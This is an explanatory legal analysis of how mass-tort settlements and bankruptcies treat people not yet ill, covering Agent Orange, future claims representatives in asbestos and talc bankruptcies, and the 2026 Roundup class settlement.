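Scholars disagree about the 2001 ruling. Gordon (2023), in *Fairness and Due Process in Class Settlements*, argues that the court should not have used a term of the settlement to undo a class certified earlier. He reads Amchem as barring courts from relying on settlement terms either to approve a class or to defeat one. He admits that the result is appealing for people with latent injuries. But his rule would leave them little basis for challenging the settlement, because the cutoff was the clearest evidence that their interests had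 been sacrificed.

At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice Breyer asked how many times courts must decide whether representation was adequate. One possible answer is once for each group with different interests. For veterans who fell ill after 1994, a court should have decided this before Weinstein approved the plan.

### What the veterans' department paid

Veterans with Isaacson's and Stephenson's diseases did have another source of money. Under the Agent Orange Act of 1991 and related rules, the Department of Veterans Affairs presumes that certain diseases in people who served in Vietnam, including both men's cancers, result from their service. A veteran with a listed disease does not have to prove its cause, and for most of these diseases it doesn't matter how long after service the disease appears. Without the presumption, according to a guide by the postal workers' union APWU, a veteran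 needs medical evidence linking the disease to the herbicide.

The payments are also much larger. In 2025 the department paid a totally disabled veteran living alone about $3,830 a month. That is roughly what the settlement fund paid its average recipient in total, although prices have more than doubled since the fund began paying.

The Department of Veterans Affairs could also extend its help as the science changed. In 2010 it added Parkinson's disease, ischemic heart disease and a group of leukemias to the list. In *VA Encourages Affected Vietnam Veterans to File Claims*, the department estimated that up to 200,000 veterans might qualify as a result, nearly four times as many people as the settlement fund ever paid. Weinstein had considered presuming that every Vietnam veteran had been exposed, as the department already did in 1985, but decided against it because every extra claim on a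 fixed fund reduces everyone else's payment. The department can be more generous because taxpayers cover the cost of new claims.

For the same reason, the manufacturers pay nothing toward these benefits. The presumption also covers people whose illness has nothing to do with Agent Orange, since heart disease is common among older men. It applies only to those who served. Vietnamese people harmed by the spraying sued the same companies, but the Second Circuit rejected their case in 2008, reasoning that the military had used the herbicide to protect its troops from ambush and not as a weapon against people.

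## Imerys Talc and the choice of the representative

Section 524(g) requires a representative for future victims, a protection that the healthy Vietnam veterans did not have in 1984. The section does not say how to choose the representative, so companies have usually chosen the person themselves, often before filing for bankruptcy, and paid the person's fees. In the bankruptcy of Imerys Talc America, which mined talc and sold it to manufacturers, a federal appeals court decided in 2022 how independent the representative must be.

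### From the company's search to the court's order

Duro Dyne, which makes metal parts for heating and air conditioning, followed the usual sequence. According to *Vara v. Duro Dyne Nat'l Corp* (Shipp, 2019), a district judge's ruling on appeal, the company began talks in 2015 with lawyers for people who were already ill, aiming to agree on a plan before the bankruptcy started, which saves time and legal fees. In May 2017 the two sides began looking for someone to represent future victims, and Duro Dyne chose Lawrence Fitzpatrick, who already held that position in six completed asbestos bankruptcies and three unfinished ones.

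Under his contract, Fitzpatrick owed loyalty only to future victims, and Duro Dyne, which paid him, had no right to control his work. The other parties gave him a draft of the main terms, and he negotiated over it for eight months through his own lawyers. He had some leverage because Duro Dyne had agreed not to file for bankruptcy until he consented to a plan. But the company could dismiss him for cause, which included failing to pursue the negotiations productively.

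Duro Dyne filed for bankruptcy on September 7, 2018, with a finished plan, and four days later asked the judge to appoint Fitzpatrick. The judge appointed him on October 17, after two hearings. By then Fitzpatrick had negotiated and accepted the plan, though he could still object to it.

Fitzpatrick had won some useful terms. The trust would not pay for asbestosis or other milder conditions, and 90 percent of its money would go to people with mesothelioma. Those rules guard against the flood of mild claims that overwhelmed Manville's trust. But nobody had yet set the payment percentage, which present victims want high and future victims want low. When a lawyer asked him what he had done against the present claimants' wishes, he replied, "I don't think we've reached the stage where we would be adverse yet."

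An insurer's lawyer also asked which changes Fitzpatrick had proposed to the draft. The judge did not allow the question, partly because Fitzpatrick and the present claimants were allies in getting money from the company and its insurers, and allies may keep their communications confidential. Shipp upheld that decision but noted that people who agree on the size of a fund can still be opponents over how to divide it. The objectors therefore could not find out how hard Fitzpatrick had bargained.

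### The Justice Department's objections

The U.S. Trustee is a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases and has no role in running compensation trusts. In September 2018 he opposed Fitzpatrick's appointment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Trustee Program Files Objection* describes this as the program's first objection to a company's proposed representative in an asbestos case.

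*Objection of the United States Trustee to Debtors' Motion* (2018) compares letting the company choose the future victims' representative to letting the target of an investigation choose the investigator. It explains how a weak representative can hurt future victims. The company wants to pay as little as possible, and the lawyers for present claimants want quick, generous payments for their clients, so the two can agree on a smaller total that favors selected present claimants and leaves future victims with an underfunded trust.

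Something similar happened in the bankruptcy of ACandS, an earlier case in which Fitzpatrick was the representative. Shortly before filing, the company directed most of its insurance money to the clients of a few law firms. Under the proposed plan, some people who had been exposed to asbestos but were not sick would have been paid in full, while a mesothelioma victim outside the favored groups would probably have received nothing. Fitzpatrick vouched for the plan's fairness. The judge recommended against approving it because it discriminated against future victims, and Fitzpatrick joined the appeal.

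The U.S. Trustee's evidence from Duro Dyne was weaker. Fitzpatrick had received about $19,000 before the filing, enough for 38 hours of work over fifteen months at $500 an hour. The U.S. Trustee thought this looked more like a consultant's quick review than a hard negotiation. But the figure excludes the time of Fitzpatrick's lawyers, who did the negotiating, and the bankruptcy judge found that he had bargained over the terms in substance. The U.S. Trustee also pointed out that the plan made Fitzpatrick the trust's permanent representative, potentially for life. The judge found that he had never demanded the post. Fitzpatrick would still lose it, however, if the plan failed.

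The objection also cited a study showing that 60 percent of asbestos trusts had cut their payment percentages between 2008 and 2018. A claim at those trusts was worth 46 percent less on average than a decade earlier. Future victims have therefore done badly, but the study can't show how much of the loss came from the way representatives were chosen, because companies had chosen nearly all of them and there were few others to compare. Bad forecasts would have reduced the percentages even if the representatives had fought harder.

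Such objections may benefit several groups. White and Williams' *Garlock Five Years Later*, a law firm's overview, traces the department's campaign to a 2017 letter in which 20 state attorneys general asked it to fight abuse of asbestos trusts. Companies that still face asbestos suits also want this abuse stopped. Future victims gain too when trusts reject false claims, because each false payment leaves less money for them, while people paid earlier lose little.

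### Fairbanks: a contest with the same winner

The U.S. Trustee went further in the bankruptcy of the Fairbanks Company, a valve maker with 36 employees in Rome, Georgia. Fairbanks had paid more than $30 million to resolve about 2,500 asbestos cases since 2005 and had more than 1,300 pending. It hoped to create a trust with about $40 million from an insurer and the proceeds from selling the business. The company nominated James Patton, a Delaware lawyer who had represented future victims in five asbestos bankruptcies. The U.S. Trustee proposed three other people.

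Judge Bonapfel heard all four candidates testify in March 2019 and asked whom future victims would want to hire. He decided that a company's choice deserves no deference and that a representative must be more than "disinterested", the bankruptcy-law term for someone without a financial stake in the case or recent employment with the company. He thought the closest model was the guardian ad litem, but he expected an advocate who would negotiate, which Fibreboard's guardian could not do.

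Bonapfel shared the U.S. Trustee's worry that the same professionals work together repeatedly in these cases, so a representative who rocks the boat "may not be in the next boat." He still appointed Patton. He wrote that all four candidates were qualified, but Patton's experience would let him find the important provisions quickly, which would cost less in the end than hiring a newcomer at a lower hourly rate. The judge also believed Patton's testimony that he would fight for future victims even if it hurt his prospects.

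The opinion does not examine what future victims received in Patton's five earlier cases. Those outcomes would have been better evidence of his independence than his own testimony, and Gibson's manual advises judges to look at them.

Shipp ruled on the Duro Dyne appeal a few months later. He agreed that a company's nominee deserves no deference, but held that a judge need not look for other candidates and that the representative only had to be disinterested. He reasoned that Congress had modeled the statute on the Manville and UNR bankruptcies, and that the UNR judge had asked for a "disinterested" person. He also thought the representative had too little power to need a higher standard.

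The terms of Duro Dyne's proposed trust support him on the last point. The trustee needed the representative's consent to change the payment percentage, but the representative could not refuse unreasonably. If the representative did not reply in time, his silence counted as consent, and if he kept objecting, he had to prove that his objection was valid. These terms are a reason to worry that the representative had too little power, but it doesn't follow that a weak representative can be less loyal.

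### Patton and Imerys's insurers

In late 2018, before filing for bankruptcy, Imerys hired Patton to negotiate for future victims. More than 14,000 people had sued it over its talc, and it could no longer afford to fight the claims. Patton's contract ended in February 2019, on the day Imerys filed and asked the court to appoint him as the future victims' representative. He used his own law firm, Young Conaway, as his counsel.

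Since 2010, Young Conaway had represented two insurers, Continental and National Union, in a dispute with two pump makers that wanted the insurers' policies to cover asbestos injuries. Both insurers had issued policies to Imerys or its predecessors. The firm was therefore working to limit what the insurers paid in the pump case, while Patton would want them to pay as much as possible in the Imerys case.

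Patton had disclosed the connection, but the insurers at first objected only to his work for Imerys before the filing. Laurie Silverstein, the bankruptcy judge, raised the firm's insurance work herself and asked for more information. Patton then showed that the two insurers had agreed in advance to let the firm take part in bankruptcies like this one. The firm had also set up an ethical wall between his team and the lawyers on the pump case. The insurers did not object to the conflict until then, two months after the deadline. The judge appointed Patton on June 3, 2019.

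Krause (2022) wrote the Third Circuit's opinion in *In re Imerys Talc America*, which upheld the appointment and set a higher standard than Shipp's. A representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to future victims and be able to advocate for them effectively.

Krause argued mainly from the wording of the Bankruptcy Code. Congress required a "disinterested person" in eleven other sections but not in the one on future claims representatives. The eleven sections mostly cover people who serve the whole bankruptcy and should be impartial, while this representative is supposed to take a side. Congress called this person a "legal representative", a term that lawyers use for someone with duties of loyalty to absent people. Krause compared the representative to a creditors' committee with one member.

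Unlike Bonapfel, Krause did not call the future claims representative a guardian ad litem, because a guardian can bind the people he represents, while the representative only takes part in negotiating the plan. Bonapfel had thought this difference unimportant, since the plan will bind future victims in the end. His view fits their situation better, because a person who falls ill in 2040 loses the right to sue Imerys whether the representative or the judge took it away.

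Patton met Krause's standard even so, for several reasons:

- The insurers' advance consent disposed of their own complaint about the firm's divided loyalties.
- Patton had never worked on the pump case, and his firm had billed only a few hours on it since 2016 and none since 2018.
- The insurers identified no confidential information from that case that the firm might use in this one.
- A conflict does not disqualify a representative automatically. The judge has to ask how much it could harm future victims.

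The insurers could consent only for themselves, not for future victims. For future victims, the appointment depended on the other reasons, and the record contained little evidence on those because the insurers had objected so late. Krause suspected that the insurers were using the issue to delay the plan. The U.S. Trustee had noted in Duro Dyne that insurers are poor guardians of future victims' interests, since a weak representative may save insurers money.

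| Case | Company's nominee | Standard the judge used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duro Dyne | Fitzpatrick | Disinterest | Appointed 2018, upheld 2019 |
| Maremont, another asbestos case | Patton | Disinterest | Appointed 2019 |
| Fairbanks | Patton | Similar to a guardian ad litem | Appointed 2019 |
| Imerys | Patton | Independence, loyalty and effective advocacy | Appointed 2019, upheld 2022 |

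The Justice Department objected in all four cases, and the judges appointed the company's nominee every time. The higher standard may still matter in a case with a worse conflict of interest. But Krause did not require judges to consider rival candidates, so a company that nominates an experienced lawyer with a clean record is likely to get its choice.

### What the representatives are paid to do

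In *Representing the Mass in Mass Tort Bankruptcy* (2026), Michael Francus, a law professor at the University of Virginia, studied how common this pattern is. He covered bankruptcies from 2013 to 2022 that had a future claims representative or an official committee of injured people. For each one, he recorded who chose the representatives, how much they earned, how their fees worked and who supervised them.

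He found that the company generally selects the future claims representative and that judges approve the choice even when others object. The same people return from case to case, usually specializing in one type of injury, so companies can judge them by their past performance. Committee members, by contrast, are chosen by the U.S. Trustee and are mostly clients of the law firms with the most cases. Those firms can watch the committee's lawyers closely and have a reason to, because they receive a percentage of what their clients recover. Future victims have no firm to watch their representative in this way.

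Some representatives bill by the hour without a limit, and others have capped fees. The caps began in two bankruptcies of Catholic dioceses, after people objected that the fees would reduce what victims of sexual abuse received. Francus found only a loose connection between a representative's pay and what future victims recovered. Recovery depends heavily on the company's assets, its secured debts (which are paid first), and the claims of other creditors. It also depends on the number of future victims, who are the majority in asbestos cases but often only 5 to 10 percent in sexual abuse cases.

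Representatives may still make a difference despite this finding. A skilled representative in a poor company's bankruptcy might double what future victims get and still win less than a lazy one in a rich company's. But the finding does mean that a high fee isn't evidence of good work.

Francus proposes that judges stop deferring to companies when choosing the representative and either defer to the U.S. Trustee or make candidates compete before a neutral judge. He would also limit the representative to estimating what share of the claims will come from future victims and insisting on that share of the fund, since the committee already has reason to get as much money as possible. The representative could then be paid a flat fee.

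The kind of competition he wants took place in Fairbanks, and Patton won. In the 1980s, the UNR judge invited the U.S. Trustee to suggest a representative, but he declined. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *'Disinterestedness' Governs Approval of a Future Claimants' Representative* draws the lesson from Duro Dyne that a U.S. Trustee who dislikes a nominee should propose someone else or prove a conflict.

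There is a serious case for appointing experienced insiders. Krause cited a list of 29 large asbestos trusts that existed or were proposed in 2010. Seven people on it each represented future victims at two or more of the trusts. Disqualifying everyone whose firm had worked on related insurance disputes would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Speed also matters. Bonapfel warned that if Fairbanks failed to get a plan approved, present claimants would probably use up all the money. *Conquering the Chaos of Uncertainty*, a 2023 article from Patton's own firm, calls the combination of representative, trust and injunction an effective and elegant solution. The firm earns money from that system, but its financial interest doesn't make the point about expertise wrong.

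A narrow role would save money, but it relies on present claimants to bargain well for everyone. Suppose a company could be pushed to pay $300 million, and experts expect 10,000 present claims and 20,000 future ones of equal value. The representative secures two thirds of the fund, which gives each future victim $10,000. If the present claimants' lawyers settle for $150 million because the company will pay their clients sooner, the representative still secures the correct share, but each future victim receives only $5,000 because the fund is too small. The ACandS plan is a reason to take this risk seriously.

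The same thing happens if the total is right but 40,000 future victims appear instead of 20,000. Estimating that number is what went wrong at Manville, so the narrow role still includes the hardest part of the job. The role would also have to cover the rules on medical evidence and false claims, since future victims suffer most when a trust pays too easily.

Francus's proposal is therefore most convincing for sexual abuse cases, where future victims are a small minority whose interests mostly match the committee's. In asbestos cases, future victims are the majority, and their representative would depend on lawyers for the minority. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022) summarizes a different proposal by Sergio Campos and Samir Parikh. They would rebuild the representative's role to make it more effective and have the bankruptcy court work with ordinary trial courts to estimate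 claims, so that trusts are less likely to run out of money early.

### Talc victims who are not yet ill

When the Third Circuit ruled on Patton's appointment in June 2022, Imerys had been in bankruptcy for more than three years, and no court had confirmed its plan. Future victims had an experienced representative and the prospect of a trust that would have to treat them much like present claimants, but no trust was paying anyone.

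Imerys had supplied talc to Johnson & Johnson for its baby powder. Johnson & Johnson also tried to use bankruptcy, although it was far from insolvent. In a maneuver known as the Texas two-step, it moved its talc liabilities to a subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. It tried this three times. In the last attempt, announced in September 2024, it committed about $8 billion to resolve all current and future ovarian cancer claims. It reported that the future claims representative and about 83 percent of current claimants supported the plan, but the judge rejected it in 2025.

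In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson made a deal outside bankruptcy that it called a "comprehensive resolution" of the remaining talc litigation, covering roughly 76,000 ovarian cancer claims (Johnson & Johnson, 2026). The estimated cost is $5.5 billion, an average of about $72,000 per claim before lawyers' fees. *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (Chapman, 2026) reports that at least 95 percent of the remaining claimants must take part. The company had already settled most of the mesothelioma cases (Carrier Management, 2026).

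The agreement does not cover people who are not yet ill. It applies only to current plaintiffs, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Consumers' Association of Penang's *Johnson & Johnson to Pay $5.5 Billion Settlement in Talc Cancer Lawsuit* (2026), a reprinted news report, notes that the rejected bankruptcy plans would have covered future lawsuits.

A woman who used the powder for years and develops ovarian cancer in 2030 will therefore have no share of the $5.5 billion, but she will have lost no rights. She can sue a company that can afford to pay, much as buyers of used GM cars could. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Talc Jury Awards $1.56 Billion to Asbestos Cancer Victim* reports that a Baltimore jury awarded $1.56 billion to a woman with mesothelioma who had used the company's powder for more than 40 years, and that a Los Angeles jury awarded $40 million to two women with ovarian cancer.

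Few plaintiffs win anything like this. Johnson & Johnson has won some talc trials and persuaded appeals courts to reduce other verdicts. When it announced the 2026 deal, it also cited a federal court ruling in its favor on whether talc caused the plaintiffs' cancers. The woman diagnosed in 2030 would have to prove that talc caused her cancer.

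## The Roundup settlement of 2026

In 2026 Bayer, a German drug and farm-chemicals company, settled over the weedkiller Roundup on terms that bind people who are not yet ill. Johnson & Johnson's talc deal the same year left such people free to sue. Monsanto began selling Roundup in 1974, and Bayer took on the lawsuits when it bought Monsanto in 2018. About 200,000 claims have followed, mostly from people who blame Roundup for their non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer Joe Isaacson developed after Vietnam.

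Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and scientific authorities disagree with each other about the risk. As Lieb (2026) reports in *Judge approves $7 billion settlement for Roundup weedkiller cancer claims*, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer when people use it as directed.

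### The proposal that failed in 2021

Vince Chhabria, a judge on the US District Court for the Northern District of California, oversees the Roundup lawsuits in the federal courts. In February 2021, lawyers for some of the plaintiffs asked him to approve a class settlement with Monsanto. It covered people who had lymphoma but had not yet hired a lawyer, and people who had used Roundup and were still healthy. He refused that May in *Pretrial Order No. 235* (2021) because he found the deal "clearly unreasonable" for the healthy group.

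The healthy group would have received medical monitoring and access to a compensation fund, both for about four years. Experts on both sides had told Chhabria that the disease generally takes 10 or 15 years to develop after exposure, so many people would fall ill after the fund had closed. Payments to people who were already ill might also use up the money sooner. The monitoring would have been of little use because doctors generally cannot detect this cancer before it causes symptoms. In the diet-drug settlement, by contrast, a heart scan showed the damage at once.

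Someone who fell ill in time to claim would probably have received between $10,000 and $60,000. Those who turned the money down, or fell ill too late to claim it, could still sue, but not for punitive damages. The jury would also hear the opinion of a seven-member science panel on whether Roundup can cause lymphoma. Monsanto had lost the argument over expert evidence in all three trials it had faced, so the plaintiffs had more to lose than Monsanto did from a new opinion, even a neutral one.

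The lawyers who negotiated the deal argued that giving up punitive damages hardly mattered, since most future victims would never get a trial date. Chhabria replied that the waiver would lower Monsanto's settlement offers even to victims who never got one. He also saw no danger that the money would run out before later plaintiffs could collect, because Bayer was wealthy and still earning from Roundup.

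Chhabria's last objection was to the advertisement. It began by asking whether readers had been exposed to weedkillers, and then offered money to people with lymphoma. Healthy readers would probably stop there, without learning that the settlement could limit their right to sue. He left open whether any advertisement could be good enough for people who aren't ill and may not know about their exposure.

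### The money in the 2026 settlement

The next proposal went to a state court in St. Louis, where Bayer has its North American crop science division. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) is dated February 17, the same day as the lawsuit it settles. It covers people in the United States who were exposed to Roundup before that date. Subclass 1 consists of those diagnosed with non-Hodgkin lymphoma by March 4, 2026, and Subclass 2 of everyone else.

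Each subclass has its own lawyers, as Amchem requires. Eric Holland and Michael Ketchmark represent the people who are still healthy. Joseph Rice, who helped negotiate the Amchem settlement, is one of the four lawyers for the people already ill. The separation is incomplete because all six lawyers also jointly represent the whole class.

The headline figure of $7.25 billion is a maximum. Monsanto pays $1 billion in 2026 and then makes 16 annual payments, which fall from $550 million to $250 million and total $5.25 billion. The last $1 billion is available only if the money runs short at the end. It can go only to people who used Roundup at work and to certain people who leave the settlement, so home gardeners who stay in cannot receive any of it.

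The size of an award depends on whether the person used Roundup at work or at home, how old they were at diagnosis, and whether the lymphoma is aggressive or slow-growing.

| Lymphoma and age at diagnosis | Average award, use at work | Average award, use at home |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, under 60 | $165,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive, 60 to 77 | $105,000 | $30,000 |
| Slow-growing, under 60 | $85,000 | $25,000 |
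| Slow-growing, 60 to 77 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Any type, 78 or older | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The age bands work against people whose illness takes a long time to appear. A groundskeeper with an aggressive lymphoma at 59 falls into the $165,000 group. If the same exposure makes him ill at 78, he gets about $10,000.

Claimants must also show at least 16 hours of exposure, or some exposure on ten different days. Anyone who proves less gets $150. The victim's spouse, children and parents share 1 percent of the award, which is deducted from the victim's payment. The definition of these relatives has no exception for someone who marries the victim years from now, so a future husband could lose his own claim in return for at most about $1,650 if the victim receives an average top award.

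### What a person diagnosed later can do

Class members had until June 4, 2026, to opt out. A woman who missed that date and falls ill in 2035 cannot go straight to court. She has to take these steps:

1. She files a claim within six years of her diagnosis, or longer if her state's deadline for suing allows it, and before the sixteenth annual payment. She needs proof of exposure and a pathology report or blood test.
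2. The administrators place her in one of the groups above and offer her an award.
3. If she wants to refuse it, she must ask for reconsideration within 45 days and apply for extra money from a fund for extraordinary cases. Nobody has a deadline for answering her.
4. She can then leave the settlement and sue for her losses, but never for punitive damages.

Someone whose award is still unpaid after five years may also leave, on the same condition.

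According to a draft of the class notice published by Motley Rice, people who are still healthy after the sixteenth payment regain the right to sue for all damages, including punitive damages. Someone who falls ill shortly before that payment therefore has weaker rights than someone who falls ill shortly after it, even if they sprayed the same fields.

Suing can also cost other victims money. Once 500 people have refused their awards, Monsanto may deduct 1.25 times the award from its future payments each time another person refuses and sues, and a further 3.75 times the award if the case comes within 90 days of trial. A gardener who turns down $40,000 and gets within 90 days of trial would reduce the fund by $200,000. Similar deductions apply if more than 650 people who opted out at the start sue. These can reach nine times the average award, but the agreement limits the extra deductions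 to $400 million in total.

These rules protect Monsanto from paying both a full settlement and a long series of verdicts. But when one future victim decides to sue, the rules leave the others worse off, and the lawyers for Subclass 2 represent both.

### The future claimants' objection

On June 4, seventy-two healthy people objected through their lawyers in *Objection to Proposed Class Action Settlement and Brief in Support* (Gras, Kirkendall and Masterman, 2026). Some had sprayed Roundup every week at work. One had used it at home every month from 1975 to 2018, and another had been exposed to it as a child at her grandparents' house. The objectors argued that the settlement violated their constitutional right to due process.

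The class can include people who never used Roundup, such as someone who stood near a neighbor's sprayer on a windy day. If she later develops lymphoma, her claim may be worth $150. The brief opens by warning that "anyone reading this brief" could belong to the class, because the definition covers those who "saw" someone apply Roundup. This is a little too strong, because the agreement also requires contact with the product, such as breathing it in, and leaves out people who only watched and had no reason to suspect a weedkiller.

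#### Notice

None of the 72 had received the official notice. They knew about the settlement only because they had already hired lawyers to look into possible Roundup claims, and the lawyers told them. Clients of the same lawyers are not a representative sample, so this doesn't show how many people the notice reached, but they had more reason than most people to pay attention to news about Roundup.

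The headline of the notice names farmers, landscapers, groundskeepers and gardeners before "Others Exposed to Weed Killers". Gras and colleagues think most home users would assume the notice was meant for professionals. The *Settlement Class Notice* says that readers who do nothing give up their right to sue and get $0 unless they submit a claim.

#### A choice without the facts

A healthy person who did read the notice could not tell whether to stay in the settlement. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma is a group of diseases, none of which makes up more than 30 percent of cases. About 89 percent of people with follicular lymphoma, a common slow-growing type, survive at least five years, compared with 65 percent for the most common aggressive type. Some patients need no treatment at first, while others need CAR T-cell therapy, which re-engineers the patient's own immune cells and can cost more than $1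 million.

The settlement offers extra money for such cases through a fund for extraordinary circumstances, but the fund cannot exceed 5 percent of each year's payment. In each of the final six years, that is at most $12.5 million, shared among everyone who qualifies.

The objectors concede that the settlement may be a good deal for some of them. Someone who develops a mild lymphoma soon would probably do better by staying in, while someone who develops an aggressive one in fourteen years might do better in court. Nobody in Subclass 2 can know in advance which kind they will develop, or when. The objectors argue that this uncertainty also undermines their representation, because the people who speak for the subclass may all turn out to have mild cases.

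Gras and colleagues also argue that the terms discouraged people from opting out. Lawyers can collect fees from the settlement only if they state in writing that they consider it fair and will do their best to recommend it to their clients. A lawyer who thought some clients should opt out therefore had to choose between saying so and collecting those fees.

#### Inflation and the queue

Monsanto's payments do not rise with prices. If prices rise by about 50 percent over the next sixteen years, as they did over the past sixteen, the last payment of $250 million will be worth about $167 million in today's money. It would have to be $375 million to keep its value.

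The agreement raises individual awards with inflation, by up to 2.5 percent a year from the fifth annual payment. Since the annual payments stay fixed, each one covers fewer people as awards grow. If the average award is $50,000 today and rises by the maximum each year, it will be about a third higher by the sixteenth payment. At that point, $250 million will cover fewer than 4,000 people instead of 5,000, before any costs.

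People who are already ill will also receive much of the money. Gras and colleagues calculate that paying 60,000 current cases could take ten years, assuming $77,500 per case. They call this the median of the settlement's nine payment levels, but the median is $40,000. The administrators must raise the awards if the average would otherwise be below $50,000, so $50,000 is a safer assumption. At that rate, current victims would receive $3 billion. Lawyers' fees of $600 million would bring the total to $3.6 billion, which Monsanto will have paid by the seventh annual payment.

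That leaves about $2.65 billion of the scheduled money for future victims, enough for 53,000 awards at the same average. It would cover more awards if many current victims take the agreement's smaller quick payments, and fewer once awards rise with inflation. The agreement uses 90,000 future claims as a benchmark and raises awards if there is money for more than that, so its drafters evidently thought 90,000 claims were possible.

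If too many people claim, the administrators cannot cut the awards below the amounts in the table, so people would wait longer, and some might never be paid. Home users would wait the longest, because each year's money goes first to the groups with the largest awards. Manville's trust instead reduced the percentage it paid everyone when claims exceeded the forecast.

#### What the objectors wanted instead

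The objectors asked the court to drop Subclass 2 from the settlement or change its terms. The settlement could bind only people who choose to file a claim after their diagnosis, or it could let people leave at that point with all their rights, including the right to seek punitive damages.

Either change would deal with the problem of choosing blind, but it would also remove most of what Bayer was paying for. People with weak cases would take the money, those with strong cases would sue, and Bayer would face costs like those of the diet-drug settlement. On those terms, it might have offered much less, or nothing for people who were still healthy.

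### The case for the settlement

Holland, the lawyer for future claimants, defended the deal in AAP's press release *Court Authorizes Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*. He said it "locks in compensation for victims over the next two decades" at a time when legal risks could wipe out their claims.

The record in court supported him. More than 125,000 people had sued since 2015, but juries had decided only 24 cases. By 2026 Monsanto had won 13 of the 24, although in 2021 Chhabria had described it as "continuing to lose trials left and right". Plaintiffs could still win enormous awards, such as $2.1 billion from a Georgia jury in 2025, according to Fortune's *Bayer reaches $7.25 billion settlement over claims that Roundup caused cancer* (2026).

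The 2026 terms were also better than those of 2021 in several ways.

| | 2021 proposal | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Money available to future victims | About 4 years | 16 annual payments, up to 4 more for some |
| Typical award | $10,000 to $60,000 | Averages of $10,000 to $165,000 |
| Suing after diagnosis | Yes, without first filing a claim | Yes, after the claims process |
| Punitive damages | No | No, unless still healthy when the program ends |
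| Medical monitoring | About 4 years | None |

Chhabria's refusal therefore seems to have helped future victims, much as Judge Brody's refusal of the first football settlement did. Someone who falls ill in 2027 would probably have missed the fund proposed in 2021 but can claim from the new one.

#### Durnell

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that people cannot sue Bayer in state courts for failing to warn them about cancer, because federal rules do not require a cancer warning on Roundup's label and states may not add labeling requirements of their own. Most Roundup plaintiffs had argued that Monsanto should have warned them. *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement*, a commentary by the lawyer Goldfarb, says the decision rules out the legal theory behind most of the claims in the Missouri class.

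Plaintiffs can still argue that Roundup was badly designed or that Monsanto was negligent or dishonest. In October a Missouri jury rejected all three arguments in the first Roundup verdict after the ruling.

Durnell makes the settlement look much better for the people in it. Someone who opted out in April gave up a payment to keep a right to sue that lost most of its value two months later, while those who stayed in kept the payment. Settlements are meant to protect people from this kind of loss, and that protection is the strongest answer to the objection that future victims were giving up valuable claims.

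It is a weaker answer for someone who will fall ill in 2038. Congress could change the law on labels by then, or the EPA could change its view of glyphosate, and a right to sue that is nearly worthless in 2026 might become valuable again. It could also lose value if new studies clear glyphosate. The ruling also has no bearing on whether anyone told these people about the deal. Goldfarb adds that the ruling leaves open whether the lawyers assembled the class merely to contain Monsanto's liability.

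#### The risk of bankruptcy

Timothy Boyer, the St. Louis judge who approved the settlement, saw a risk that Bayer would file for bankruptcy without it. Chhabria had seen no such risk in 2021. The danger may have grown since then, because the new settlement comes on top of the $16 billion Bayer had already set aside for Roundup. Lieb also reports that litigation costs had led Bayer to consider withdrawing Roundup from American farming. But a company that wants a settlement approved benefits, as Fibreboard did, when a judge believes the company might otherwise fail.

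The agreement gives victims some protection if Monsanto goes bankrupt. Monsanto must put $1 billion into a separate security fund. If it stops paying during a bankruptcy, victims whose awards are not fully paid share that money and regain all their rights, including the right to seek punitive damages, though Monsanto might by then be unable to pay.

Gras and colleagues compare the settlement unfavorably with asbestos bankruptcies, where the law requires a trust to treat present and future victims alike. The comparison is limited because Congress wrote those protections only for asbestos.

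### Two courts and a judgment

Boyer gave preliminary approval in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Bayer Wins Court Nod for $7.25 Billion Roundup Settlement* (2026) reported. Lawyers in the federal cases then asked Chhabria to block parts of the deal. At a hearing on April 30, he called the opt-out procedure "bizarre", but on May 6 he declined to step in because he had no authority over a state court case.

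According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge Sends Bayer's $7.25B Roundup Settlement Back to State Court* (2026), objecting plaintiffs moved the case to federal court on May 22, where it would probably have come before Chhabria. The 72 future claimants therefore filed their objection in federal court. In June a federal judge returned the case to St. Louis. Boyer had planned to consider final approval in early July, but the dispute delayed this until the autumn.

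SEJ's *Judge Weighs "Fairness" Of $7.25B Roundup Settlement For Cancer Victims* (2026) reported that the two sides argued for hours at the fairness hearing on September 14. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer opposing the deal, called it the "worst future settlement that's ever been contemplated". He complained that it bound future victims for decades without punitive damages, while the product they had been exposed to stayed on the market. Bayer had already removed glyphosate from the new Roundup it sells to households, but the versions for farmers and other professionals still contain it.

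Boyer approved the settlement on November 20, 2026. He found the average payments "fair and adequate" and the total among the largest ever in a class settlement over mass injuries. Both findings are about the amount of money, but the future claimants had objected mainly to the notice and to having to make a choice they could not evaluate.

Bayer had reserved the right to cancel the settlement if the number of people opting out reached a threshold it kept secret. It went ahead, so either fewer people opted out or Bayer decided to accept the cost. Martin (2026) noted in *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* on December 1 that the ruling could still be appealed.

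Even if the judgment survives an appeal, a future victim can attack it later, as Isaacson and Stephenson attacked the Agent Orange settlement. At the April hearing, Chhabria described a hypothetical person who falls ill the following year, sues in federal court and ends up before him. He said he "cannot imagine ruling that that person would be bound". The remark doesn't commit him, since the case was hypothetical and he spoke before Durnell and Boyer's judgment.

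A future Roundup victim would have a harder argument than the two veterans did. The veterans had no lawyers of their own in 1984, and the fund closed before they fell ill. Roundup's future victims had separate counsel, and the fund may still be paying when they are diagnosed. They would have to argue mainly that the notice was poor and that they could not make an informed choice about opting out, issues the Supreme Court discussed in Amchem but did not decide.

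Under the agreement, Monsanto may stop paying into the fund if more than 1,000 members escape the settlement through these challenges. Everyone not yet paid would then regain the full right to sue, but after Durnell many of them would have preferred the money.

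## Commissioners for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

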